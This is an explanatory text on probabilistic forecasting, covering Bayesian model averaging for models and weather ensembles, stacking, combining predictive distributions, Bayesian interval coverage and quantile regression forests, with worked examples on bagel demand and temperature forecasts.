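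Model A gives six out of ten a probability of 20.5%. Model B's best-fitting value, a 60% chance, gives the same result a probability of 25.1%. Averaged over all its values, however, model B gives each of the eleven possible counts from zero to ten the same probability, so its marginal likelihood is only 1/11, or 9.1%. If the two models started equally likely, model A now has a weight of 69% and model B 31%. For the next rainy day, model A forecasts a 50% chance of beating the median, model B forecasts 58% after updating on the ten days, and BMA forecasts 53%.

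A better fit can outweigh the penalty for flexibility. If sales had beaten the median on nine of the ten days, model A's marginal likelihood would have been about 1% and model B's still 9.1%, giving model B a weight of 90%.

### How much the priors matter

The marginal likelihood depends on how widely a model spreads its prior over the parameters, and this can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a trial suggests that a discount sells 30 more bagels a day, with a standard error of 10. One model assumes the discount has no effect, and another gives the effect a normal prior centred on zero. If that prior has a standard deviation of 30 bagels, the data favour an effect by about 18 to 1. If the baker tries to express ignorance with a standard deviation of 10,000 bagels, the same data favour no effect by about 11 to 1, because the prior puts nearly all of its probability on absurdly large effects. Clyde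 and George discuss this problem, known as the Lindley–Bartlett paradox, as a reason not to use extremely vague priors when comparing models.

The rival model's own estimate of the effect barely changes, from 27 bagels under the narrower prior to 30 under the vague one. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) also reports that model weights are typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions, while results for the parameters within any one model are much more robust.

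The forecast also depends on the models' prior probabilities. Hinne and colleagues call this dependence arguably the main challenge of BMA, and recommend checking whether the results hold under different priors. Forecasters commonly make all the models equally likely, which favors a model that is listed in several similar versions. If a forecaster lists one model of demand and three near-copies of another, the copies together start with 75% of the probability. The number of models can also become very large. If each of 20 predictors can be in or out of a regression, there are more than a million possible models, so statisticians often use simulation to focus on the more probable ones instead of computing every weight.

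BMA improved out-of-sample predictions in the examples that Hoeting and colleagues present. In an example about patients with cirrhosis, 81% of those whom BMA put in the high-risk group died, compared with 75% for a standard method of choosing predictors and 72% for the single most probable model. The standard errors were 5 or 6 percentage points, and a comment published with their tutorial describes the advantage as small in practical terms. The comment also includes results from a dataset of 251 people with 13 predictors of body fat. A regression on all 13 predictors had 90% intervals that covered 86.4% of new cases, which was better coverage than any selection method in the tutorial achieved, but not better than BMA's. On simulated data ten times as large, the same regression covered 89.2%. The case for averaging is therefore strongest when data are scarce relative to the number of candidate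 predictors.

### The version for forecast ensembles

A weather simulation gives a single temperature with no probability attached, so it has no marginal likelihood. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) adapted BMA to such simulations. It used a University of Washington ensemble that ran one regional weather model five times, each time from a different estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Three of the estimates came from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), one from the Canadian Meteorological Centre and one from the US Navy.

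The method treats one member as the best on each occasion, without anyone knowing which, and builds the forecast in four steps:

1. **Correct each member's bias.** A linear regression of past observations on the member's past forecasts turns its new forecast fₖ into aₖ + bₖfₖ.
2. **Put a normal curve around each corrected forecast.** All the curves have the same standard deviation, σ, which represents how far the outcome tends to fall from the best member.
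3. **Estimate the weights and σ together.** The estimates are those that make the past observations most probable under the weighted sum of the curves.
4. **Adjust σ.** A numerical search finds the value that gives the lowest CRPS on the same past data, keeping everything else fixed.

The past data come from a sliding window of the 25 most recent days with forecasts and observations, across many weather stations. The resulting predictive distribution is

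p(y) = Σₖ wₖ N(y; aₖ + bₖfₖ, σ²)

where wₖ is the weight of member k, and N is the normal density at y with the given mean and variance.

The third step has no direct solution, because the weights depend on which member was best each time and nobody observes that. Raftery and colleagues use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between two calculations. The E step takes the current weights and σ as correct and computes, for every past case, the probability that each member was the best:

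zₖ = wₖ g(y | fₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ g(y | fⱼ)

Here g(y | fₖ) is the height of member k's normal curve at the observed temperature. The M step sets each member's weight to its average z over all past cases, and σ² to the average squared error, with each member's errors weighted by its z. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round improves the fit, but the algorithm can settle on a local optimum, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

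### One forecast worked through

Raftery and colleagues illustrate the method with a 48-hour temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, in June 2000. Temperatures are in kelvins (285 K is about 12 °C). The last column gives each member's typical error (root-mean-square error) over the training window, after bias correction.

| Member (source of its starting state) | Raw forecast | Bias-corrected forecast | Weight | Typical error |
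|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVN (NCEP) | 284.5 | 285.2 | 0.38 | 3.11 |
| ETA (NCEP) | 290.6 | 291.2 | 0.27 | 3.17 |
| NGM (NCEP) | 291.7 | 292.4 | 0.03 | 3.22 |
| GEM (Canada) | 290.0 | 290.8 | 0.24 | 3.36 |
| NOGAPS (US Navy) | 283.9 | 285.5 | 0.08 | 3.49 |

Two members forecast temperatures near 285 K and three near 291 K. The observed temperature was 292.6 K, higher than all five forecasts.

The weighted mean of the corrected forecasts is 288.4 K, which lies between the two groups and would have missed the outcome by more than 4 K. The full distribution had two peaks, one for each group, and its 90% interval contained the outcome. Raftery and colleagues do not publish σ for this forecast, but an illustrative value of 2.5 K gives a 90% interval from about 282.2 to 294.4 K and a 15% chance of a temperature above 292.6 K.

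With the same illustrative σ, once this case was in the training window, the E step would put the probability of having been the best member at about 51% for ETA, 41% for GEM, 7% for NGM, 1% for AVN and 0.3% for NOGAPS. NGM came closest to the outcome, but its probability is low because its weight is low and ETA and GEM were also close.

### Why the third-best member gets almost no weight

NGM had the third-lowest error over the training window but a weight of only 0.03, while GEM had a larger error and a weight of 0.24. NGM adds almost nothing to a mixture that includes ETA and AVN, because its forecasts had correlations of 0.98 with ETA's and 0.95 with AVN's, and both of those were slightly more accurate. GEM came from a different weather centre and had correlations of only 0.89 to 0.91 with the other members, so it was more often close to the outcome when they were not.

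A member with a low weight may therefore still forecast well, but the weight suggests that a forecaster could stop running it. When Raftery and colleagues removed NGM, the remaining four members gave the same 90% coverage, interval width and CRPS as all five. They advise checking the weights over a longer period and for other weather variables before dropping a member, since one that adds little to temperature forecasts may still help with other variables.

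These weights estimate how often each ensemble member is the best, since a different member can be best each day at each station. Classical BMA instead assumes that one model is right for all the data and weights each model by its posterior probability of being that model. Evidence accumulates with every observation, so the weights usually end up concentrated on one model, which *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) warns can be the wrong one. The ensemble version uses no marginal likelihood and no prior over the members, and more data only makes the estimated shares more precise. In this respect its weights are closer to those of stacking, which chooses mixture weights by the score of the combined forecast.

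### Variance between members and within them

The variance of the BMA forecast splits into two parts. Writing mₖ for the corrected forecast of member k and m for their weighted mean,

variance = Σₖ wₖ (mₖ − m)² + σ²

The sum is the between-member variance, which measures how much the members disagree. The term σ² is the within-member variance, the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which member was best. For Packwood, the between-member variance is 8.5 K². With the illustrative σ of 2.5 K, the within-member variance is 6.25 K², so the total is about 14.8 K² and the standard deviation is 3.8 K.

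The raw spread of an ensemble reflects only the differences between members, which helps explain why ensembles are often too narrow even when their spread is larger on days with larger errors. BMA adds the uncertainty around each member's forecast, so even if all five members agreed exactly, σ alone would still give a 90% interval about 8 K wide.

Since σ is the same for every forecast made from a given training window, any difference in interval width between those forecasts comes from disagreement between the members. In this ensemble, that disagreement was a weak predictor of temperature error. The correlation between daily spread and daily error was 0.18 for temperature and 0.42 for sea-level pressure.

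In the general formula, each model can have its own variance, and the within-model part becomes the weighted average of those variances.

### The original test

Raftery and colleagues first demonstrated BMA on 48-hour forecasts of surface temperature in the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. They compared it with the range of the five raw members and with climatology, here the distribution of all observed temperatures in the dataset. The range of a calibrated five-member ensemble should contain 66.7% of outcomes, so they scored intervals at that level and at 90%.

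| Forecast | Coverage of 66.7% interval | Average width | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 66.7% | 17.2 K | 90.0% | 28.3 K |
| Range of the five members | 28.7% | 2.5 K | – | – |
| BMA | 66.9% | 5.3 K | 90.0% | 9.6 K |

The raw ensemble missed 71% of outcomes. BMA had almost exactly the intended coverage, and its 90% intervals were 66% narrower than those of climatology.

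Two features of the design make BMA look better in these figures. First, Raftery and colleagues tried training windows from 10 to 60 days and chose 25 partly because coverage reached 90.0% with that window, then reported results on the same evaluation days. The exact 90% coverage is therefore partly a result of that choice, though accuracy and CRPS also stopped improving much beyond 25 days. Second, the climatology is easy to beat because it pools winter with early summer and valleys with mountains. Sea-level pressure varies much less with season and altitude, and there the BMA intervals still covered 90.4% of outcomes at a width of 8.3 millibars, against 21.8 for climatology.

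As a single-number forecast, the BMA mean had a typical error of 2.94 K, compared with 3.15 K for the best raw member and 3.18 K for the plain average of the members. Bias correction alone reduced the best member's error to 3.01 K, so it accounts for about two thirds of the BMA mean's improvement over the raw member.

Raftery and colleagues also tested BMA on simulated ensembles with known properties. When the members were unrelated to the outcome, BMA reverted to climatology, the best possible forecast in that case. When the ensemble was too narrow, the 90% intervals covered 90.4% of outcomes. BMA did slightly worse when the ensemble was perfectly calibrated or far too wide, with 66.7% intervals that covered 71.7% and 72.0% of outcomes respectively. BMA always adds σ² to the members' disagreement, so it corrects an ensemble that is too narrow more easily than one that is too wide.

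### Rain, wind and interchangeable members

Normal curves suit temperature and pressure but not wind or rain, which can't be negative and have long upper tails. Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery extended the method to wind speed, where the observations are also coarsely rounded, in *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging*. Besher and colleagues describe the gamma distribution, a skewed curve that starts at zero, as the usual choice for wind.

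For rain, each member contributes a probability of no rain and a gamma distribution for a power of the amount if it rains. Suppose three members have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their chances of a dry day are 90%, 60% and 20%. The forecast chance of a dry day is then 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04, or 67%, and the remaining 33% is spread over the possible amounts of rain.

In many ensembles the members differ only by small random changes to the starting state, so there is no reason to expect one member to forecast better than another. Raftery and colleagues propose giving such members equal weights, which requires only a small change to the EM algorithm. Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting develop the method for these ensembles, and for days when some members are missing, in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*.

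Basic BMA gives a separate distribution for each place and does not reproduce how errors at neighbouring places are correlated. It can give the chance of frost at each of 50 farms but not the chance of frost at all 50 on the same night. Besher and colleagues still listed this in 2026 as a limitation of most implementations, and added that fitting BMA over very large areas can require too much computation.

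### Uses since 2025

Recent work applies the mixture formula to choices that forecasters used to make only once. *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025) averages over the threshold above which a model treats values as extreme, and lets the averaging weights vary with the predictors. In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which forecasts where storms will start, the "models" are the possible settings of a neural network's internal weights. There are infinitely many settings, so the sum becomes an integral that researchers can only approximate. Besher and colleagues cite Qin and colleagues (2025), who combine projections from several climate models.

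*Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026), which deals with several variables being extreme at once, describes a variant called pseudo-BMA that calculates the weights differently. It replaces the marginal likelihood with the probability that a model assigns to each observation after being fitted to all the others. Because the model has already been fitted to nearly all the data, a vague prior does much less harm than in the discount example.

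Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, use the name Bayesian model averaging more loosely, because they set the weights by a rule instead of estimating them. They forecast the number of faults in each district of a British electricity network up to four days ahead, by running 51 weather forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts through a model of how weather causes faults. The high-resolution forecast starts with half the weight, and its share then falls steadily until all 51 forecasts have equal weight at 72 hours. The rule is meant to offset an ensemble spread that is often slightly too wide in the first day or two. Engineers at Scottish Power Energy Networks tried the forecasts from October 2024 to March 2025 and found them reliable enough to inform decisions.

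Maia and colleagues also average the members' quantiles instead of mixing their probabilities, which can give a much narrower distribution. For example, if two equally weighted members forecast 285 K and 291 K, each with a standard deviation of 2.5 K, their mixture has a standard deviation of about 3.9 K. Averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve at 288 K with a standard deviation of 2.5 K. This removes the between-model variance that BMA is meant to preserve, though that may be acceptable when the spread is too wide to begin with.

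Disagreement between models can also help decide where to sample next. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) averages several fast statistical stand-ins for a slow simulator, then uses the between-model variance to choose the simulator's next run. A new run is most informative where the stand-ins disagree most.

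## What happens to Bayesian model averaging when none of the models is right?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, which makes sense only if one of them is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, separate three situations, where M stands for the list of candidate models:

- **M-closed:** the process that generated the data is on the list, though the forecaster doesn't know which model it is.
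- **M-complete:** the forecaster has a true model in mind but leaves it off the list, for example because it is too slow to compute.
- **M-open:** the forecaster knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down.

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is optimal only when the true model is among the candidates (the M-closed case), a limit that Wu and Griffin (2026) also stress in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*. Forecasts of weather, prices or bagel sales are nearly always M-open, meaning that none of the candidates is the true model.

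### Why the weights pile up on one model

A model's marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each observation, given the earlier ones. The log odds between two models therefore equal the number of observations times the average difference in their log scores. If model A's log score is better by 0.02 per observation, the odds in its favor are e¹, or about 3 to 1, after 50 observations and e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, after 500.

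Suppose the baker's true demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80. Models A and B both have the right standard deviation, but their means are 461.6 and 541.6. A's expected log score is 0.02 better than B's. Once BMA relies on A alone, its 90% intervals contain only 86% of outcomes, and demand exceeds their upper limit on 12% of days. A mixture of 52% A and 48% B has an expected log score about 0.10 better than A's, five times A's advantage over B. BMA moves away from that mixture as data accumulate, because its weights are the probabilities that each model is the true one.

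Chance also affects which model BMA favours. In this example the log odds after 500 days average 10, but their standard deviation is about 22, so BMA would favour B, the worse model, in roughly a third of such records. In about nine records out of ten, one of the two models would end up with more than 95% of the weight, so even a very high weight can be due to chance.

### Choosing weights by the score of the mixture

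Stacking chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best score on outcomes the models have not seen. Wolpert and Breiman developed it in the 1990s for point forecasts, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. With the log score, the weights are those that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where the weights are at least zero and sum to one, and y₋ᵢ stands for all the observations except yᵢ.

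Suppose the baker sorts daily sales into bands and compares two models over ten days. On six days, model A gave the band that occurred a probability of 0.5 and model B gave it 0.1. On the other four days, these probabilities were reversed. If the models started equally likely, BMA's odds in favor of A are 5⁶ to 5⁴, or 25 to 1, so A gets 96% of the weight. Stacking gives A 65% and B 35%, so its mixture gives the actual band a probability of 0.36 on six days and 0.24 on four.

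| Forecast | Weight on A | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 100% | 1.34 |
| BMA | 96% | 1.30 |
| Stacking | 65% | 1.18 |

If the same pattern continued for 100 days, BMA's odds would reach about 95 trillion to 1 (5²⁰), while stacking would still give A a weight of 65%.

The models must be scored on outcomes they were not fitted to, because a flexible model gives a high probability to any outcome it was fitted to. Leave-one-out estimation fits each model to all the data except one observation, scores it on that observation, and repeats this for every observation. With 1,000 observations and eight models, that takes 8,000 fits.

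Yao and colleagues use a shortcut that fits each model once. They take a large sample of plausible parameter values from the fit and imitate leaving out yᵢ by giving less weight to the values that make yᵢ likely. A few parameter values can then receive enormous weights, so they smooth the largest 20% of the weights by fitting a curve to them. If the curve's shape indicates that the approximation is unreliable for an observation, they refit the model without that observation.

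### What the stacking experiments found

In the simplest experiment, Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models had the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, BMA put all its weight on the model with a mean of 3. Stacking kept a combination and had a better log score at every sample size except the very smallest. The combination was still not the true distribution, since a mixture of these curves is always wider than any one of them.

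They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added copies of the model with a mean of 4. BMA put more weight on that model with every copy, and BMA's forecasts got worse. Stacking was unaffected, because the copies add no new mixture to choose from.

In another experiment, the outcome depended weakly on 15 predictors, and each of the 15 candidate models contained only one of them. With samples of 5 to 200 observations, stacking had the best log scores. BMA beat picking a single model, but its advantage faded as the sample grew.

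BMA also did badly in a version where one of the candidates was the true model, containing all 15 predictors. With large samples, almost every other method put its weight on the true model, but BMA did not. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the coefficients. Stacking was unstable in this version when data were very scarce, and the leave-one-out estimates were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

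Yao and colleagues also used stacking to forecast which of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells would switch to a safer well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level, but it gave 9% to a plain logistic regression, even though that is a special case of the flexible model. At very short distances, the flexible curve showed the chance of switching falling as the safe well got further away. They treat this as a typical fluctuation of such curves at the edge of the data, and the combined forecast flattened it a little.

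Stacking combines separately fitted models, so fitting one model cannot improve the fit of another. Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, when feasible.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters often find that a simple average does as well as carefully chosen weights, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) describes the equally weighted average of distributions as hard to beat in practice. Wu and Griffin cite a 2023 study by Diebold and colleagues in which the simple average of a small, well-chosen group did at least as well as more complex schemes.

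A small calculation shows why. Suppose two unbiased forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1.0 and 1.2. If the first has weight w, the variance of the combined error is

w² + 1.2(1 − w)²

Equal weights give a variance of 0.550. The best possible weight, 0.545, lowers the variance to 0.545, an improvement of less than 1%. But the forecaster has to estimate that weight from past errors, and with 20 past forecasts the estimate is typically off by about 0.11. This raises the average variance to about 0.57, which is worse than equal weights. The estimated weight does better than equal weights only after about 120 forecasts.

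Equal weights lose their advantage when some forecasters are much worse than others. If the second forecaster's error variance were 3 instead of 1.2, estimated weights would do better than equal weights after a few forecasts.

A compromise is to estimate the weights but pull them towards equality. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, do this by putting a probability distribution over the stacking weights themselves:

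π(w | data) ∝ exp{−η n S(w)} × π(w)

Here S(w) is the average CRPS that the weights w would have given on past data, and π(w) is a prior, which can favour equal weights. The parameter η sets how strongly the data influence the result relative to the prior. A Gibbs posterior replaces the likelihood in an ordinary Bayesian posterior with an exponential term based on a loss the forecaster chooses. Wadsworth and Niemi forecast with the average weights under the Gibbs posterior.

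Four models were combined to forecast infections one week ahead in 3,000 simulated epidemics. A strong prior favoring equal weights gave the best average scores in most weeks, but a weak prior did better on the median score and was better calibrated. The strong prior therefore mainly protects against occasional very bad forecasts.

They also tested the method, with a weak prior, on forecasts of flu hospitalisations from FluSight, a contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the 2023–24 season, it had the best average CRPS in 31 of 53 regions, and BMA had the best in 17. Equal weights were best in none and worst in 36. The regions share one flu season, so they are far from 53 independent tests, and the analysis included only teams that never missed a week. Still, a season of about 29 weeks was long enough here for estimated weights to outperform equal weights.

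### Why a mixture of good forecasts is too wide

All the weighting methods so far take a weighted average of the forecasts' probabilities, called a linear pool. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if the forecasts in a pool are calibrated and differ from one another, the pool is overdispersed whatever the (positive) weights.

The proof starts from the pool's CDF, which is a weighted average of the individual CDFs, so the pool's PIT value is the same weighted average of the individual PIT values. A calibrated forecast's PIT values are uniform, with variance 1/12. An average of several such values has a smaller variance unless they are always equal, so the pool's PIT histogram has a hump in the middle.

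Pooling can still help despite the theorem, because real forecasts are often too narrow and pooling widens them. The BMA method for weather ensembles avoids overdispersion in a similar way. It estimates the spread around the best member, which is smaller than a typical member's error, so each member's curve is too narrow on its own but the mixture is about right. Gneiting and Ranjan correct an overdispersed pool by passing its CDF through a fitted curve.

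### Averaging quantiles instead

The main alternative is to average quantiles. The combined 0.9 quantile is the average of the forecasters' 0.9 quantiles, and likewise for every other probability. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) explains that averaging the quantiles of normal distributions gives another normal distribution, with the average mean and the average standard deviation.

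Suppose daily demand is 500 bagels plus an effect of the weather, an effect of local events and pure chance, each with a standard deviation of 50. One forecaster knows only the weather effect and another only the effect of events. Both are calibrated, with a standard deviation of 71. On a day when the weather adds 60 bagels and events subtract 40, their forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Long-run coverage of 90% intervals |
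|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the weather | 560 | 71 | 444 to 676 | 90% |
| Knows the events | 460 | 71 | 344 to 576 | 90% |
| Average of probabilities | 510 | 87 | 368 to 652 | 96% |
| Average of quantiles | 510 | 71 | 394 to 626 | 94% |
| Knows both | 520 | 50 | 438 to 602 | 90% |

Averaging the two means cancels some of the error, so the combined forecast should be narrower than either one. Averaging probabilities makes it wider, because the disagreement between the means adds to the spread. Averaging quantiles leaves out this disagreement, so the forecast is closer to the right width but still too wide. Neither average matches the forecast of someone who knows both effects, because both include only half of each effect.

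The comparison changes if the forecasts are rival explanations and only one can be right. In the Packwood temperature example, the mixture's 90% interval contained the outcome of 292.6 K. Averaging quantiles with the same illustrative standard deviation would give a 90% interval that ends at 292.5 K, just below the outcome.

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, review the evidence and find that it varies by field. Averaging quantiles did better on surveys of professional economic forecasters. Results for electricity prices were mixed, and the two methods were about equally accurate for wave heights. Averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate for expert judgements across many subjects, and several researchers warn that averaging quantiles understates the uncertainty. The wider tails produced by averaging probabilities are an advantage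 when forecasting extreme financial losses. In *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025), which combined 90 methods of forecasting such losses for six stock indices, averaging probabilities was one of only three approaches that passed every calibration test.

On a graph of the CDFs, averaging probabilities means averaging vertically and averaging quantiles means averaging horizontally. Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a slanted line between the two, and they choose its angle by the score on past data. The combined forecast has the same mean at every angle. If the individual forecasts are bell-shaped with equal spread, the combined variance rises steadily as the angle moves from horizontal to vertical, so the angle controls the width.

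### Do Bayesian intervals come with a guarantee?

A Bayesian 90% interval contains the outcome with 90% probability according to the model and the prior. A frequentist 90% interval comes from a procedure that contains the outcome in at least 90% of repeated uses, whatever the true parameters are. Melev and Kauermann (2025) argue in *Position* that an interval with the first property may lack the second, and that forecasters should not treat Bayesian updating as a measure of uncertainty.

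Melev and Kauermann start from the known result that, among all distributions over the parameters, the Bayesian posterior minimises the expected misfit to the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. This criterion does not include coverage, which is how often intervals contain new outcomes. They therefore treat the posterior as a set of weights on an ensemble of models and judge it by its coverage.

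If the model is right and has a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. Bayesian intervals for the parameters then come to agree with frequentist ones and have the correct frequentist coverage. The theorem offers little support for modern machine-learning models because they often have more parameters than observations.

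Melev and Kauermann simulated a regression with 20 parameters and only 30 observations. They drew the true parameters from a distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and used priors with centres from −10 to 10 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The 90% intervals contained only about half of the outcomes when the priors were furthest off. Those priors were extremely bad, as their centres were about seven of their own standard deviations from 0. Coverage also fell short of 90% when the prior was centred on 0. This is surprising, because in theory a correctly centred prior that is slightly too wide gives at least 90% coverage on average. Chance or numerical error may explain this shortfall, since the results average only ten runs.

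Widening the intervals using 30 further observations restored 90% coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5, but not when the model also lacked an important variable.

Bayesians can reply that their 90% intervals are guaranteed to contain 90% of outcomes on average if nature draws the parameters from the prior and the model is right. The prior and the model are assumptions, and checking them is part of the method. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) takes this view and argues that there is little reason to trust the conclusions of a model that predicts the observed data badly. It recommends posterior predictive checking, which means comparing data simulated from the fitted model with the real data. A prior centred on 10 would probably fail such a check, because its forecasts would be far from the observations. Frequentist intervals also depend on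 assumptions, and Melev and Kauermann acknowledge that these intervals require the right class of models.

The reply is weaker for BMA weights than for the forecasts of a single model. As in the discount example, a vaguer prior can greatly reduce a model's weight while barely changing its forecasts, so a predictive check would not reveal the problem. Stacking largely avoids this because it scores only the forecasts, but the prior can still matter when there are too few data to outweigh it.

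## How does a quantile regression forest estimate a distribution?

A quantile regression forest (QRF) needs only a table of past cases, each with its outcome and some predictors, such as the weather and the day of the week. Unlike Bayesian model averaging and stacking, it does not need several models to combine. It forecasts a distribution by reweighting the past outcomes, so the forecaster does not have to assume a bell curve or any other shape.

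### From one tree to a forest

To build a regression tree, the algorithm starts with all the past cases in one group and tries every yes-or-no question about every predictor, such as whether it rained or whether the temperature was above 18 degrees. It picks the question that splits the cases into groups with the smallest sum of squared distances between each outcome and its group's mean. It then splits each new group in the same way until the groups are small. These final groups are called leaves.

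Suppose the baker sold 380 bagels on a rainy weekday, 460 on a rainy weekend day, 500 on a dry weekday and 580 on a dry weekend day. Splitting by rain gives groups with means of 420 and 540, and the squared distances from those means add up to 6,400. Splitting by weekend gives means of 440 and 520 and a sum of 14,400. The tree splits by rain first because that sum is smaller. An ordinary regression tree then forecasts a new day's sales as the mean of the outcomes in the leaf where that day belongs.

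A single tree is unstable, because a few different cases can change an early question and everything below it. A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, averages hundreds or thousands of trees and uses two kinds of randomness to make them differ:

- **Bootstrap sampling.** Each tree has its own dataset, which the algorithm creates by drawing cases at random from the original data, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. Some cases appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. The missing cases are "out-of-bag" for that tree.
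- **Random choice of split variables.** At each split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the predictors, often a third of them. Otherwise a single strong predictor would come first in nearly every tree, and the trees would make similar errors.

### Keeping every outcome

Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, grows the trees in the usual way but keeps every outcome in each leaf, where an ordinary forest keeps only the mean. For a new case with predictors x, each tree divides a total weight of 1 equally among the past cases in the leaf where x lands. The forest then averages these weights over its k trees:

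wᵢ(x) = (1/k) Σₜ 1{case i is in the leaf of x in tree t} / (number of cases in that leaf)

The estimated CDF at any value y is the total weight of the past outcomes Yᵢ at or below y:

F(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) 1{Yᵢ ≤ y}

The α quantile is the smallest value at which this CDF reaches α.

Suppose the past outcomes are 0, 2, 3, 10 and 40, and the forest has three trees. The new case lands in a leaf holding {0, 2} in the first tree, {2, 3, 10} in the second and {2, 40} in the third.

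| Past outcome | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Average weight | CDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1.00 |

The CDF first reaches 0.5 at 2, so the median is 2. It first reaches 0.8 at 10, so the 0.8 quantile is 10. The mean is 9, the same as the prediction of an ordinary random forest, which averages the leaf means of 1, 5 and 21. The mean alone does not show the 72% chance of an outcome of 3 or less, or the one-in-six chance of 40. The forecast assigns zero probability to outcomes above 40 because a QRF can only reweight observed outcomes.

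The forest estimates every quantile from the same trees, so the 0.9 quantile can never be lower than the 0.8 quantile. Methods that fit a separate model for each quantile sometimes put them in the wrong order.

### What the consistency theorem covers

Meinshausen proves that the method is consistent. For any given x, the largest gap between the estimated CDF and the true one converges to zero, in probability, as the number of past cases grows. The proof treats the cases as independent and makes five assumptions:

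1. The predictors cover their whole range, with no empty regions.
2. As the data grow, every leaf holds more and more cases but a smaller and smaller share of the total.
3. At every split, each predictor has at least some fixed chance of selection, and each side keeps at least a fixed fraction of the cases.
4. The true distribution changes gradually as the predictors change.
5. The true CDF rises steadily, with no flat stretches.

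The proof divides the error into two parts. One is sampling noise, which shrinks as the weight spreads over more cases. The other arises because the cases in a leaf differ from the new one, and it shrinks as the leaves become narrower in every predictor.

Real applications often break these assumptions. Sales and deaths are whole numbers, so their CDFs are flat between one number and the next. Standard software also lets trees keep splitting until the leaves hold about five cases, however large the dataset, while the proof requires leaves to hold more cases as the dataset grows. Meinshausen thinks a longer proof could drop this requirement.

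The theorem provides no rate at which the error shrinks, so it gives no guarantee for any particular sample size. Meinshausen notes that it also does not distinguish useful predictors from useless ones, and that it holds even for a single tree, although one tree performs far worse than a large forest in practice. *Reliable Real-Time Value at Risk Estimation via Quantile Regression Forest* (2026) points out, in the context of financial losses, that a consistent estimator can still make rare but arbitrarily large errors. The paper proves a stronger result, that the average squared error of the estimated quantile goes to zero. The proof requires a limit on how heavy the tails of the outcomes can be, and trees whose splits do not depend on the outcomes in their leaves.

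### The original tests

Meinshausen compared the QRF with four other methods on five small datasets: house prices in Boston, ozone levels, the age of abalone, the working time needed to buy a Big Mac in 69 cities, and fuel use in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. Two of the methods were linear quantile regression with and without interactions between predictors, which fits a separate linear equation for each quantile. The other two were single trees built for one quantile at a time, in constant and polynomial versions.

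The measure was the quantile loss, which for a forecast q of the α quantile and an outcome y is

α(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − α)(q − y) otherwise.

If the forecast 0.9 quantile of the baker's demand is 600 bagels, demand for 650 gives a loss of 0.9 × 50 = 45, while demand for 550 gives a loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5. The true quantile has the lowest expected loss, for the same reason that the baker's best stock level is a quantile of demand. Meinshausen used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and forecasts each part with a model fitted to the other four.

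No competing method was significantly better than the QRF on any dataset, and the QRF was often significantly better. Linear quantile regression with interactions did surprisingly well near the middle of the distribution, but the QRF was usually better near the extremes. The QRF also performed well when Meinshausen added a randomly shuffled copy of every predictor, which doubles the number of predictors without adding information.

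The datasets had between 51 and 506 cases, which is too few to learn much about the far tails. Among 51 states, the chance that even one outcome exceeds the true 0.995 quantile is less than one in four.

All but 10 of the 506 Boston house prices fell inside their 95% intervals. A calibrated forecast would have missed about 25, so the 98% coverage suggests that the intervals were too wide, although Meinshausen presents it as the expected result. Coverage on the other datasets ranged from 90.2% for fuel use to 98.6% for Big Macs. The intervals also varied greatly in width from case to case, and the forest forecast the next day's ozone about five times more accurately on some days than on others.

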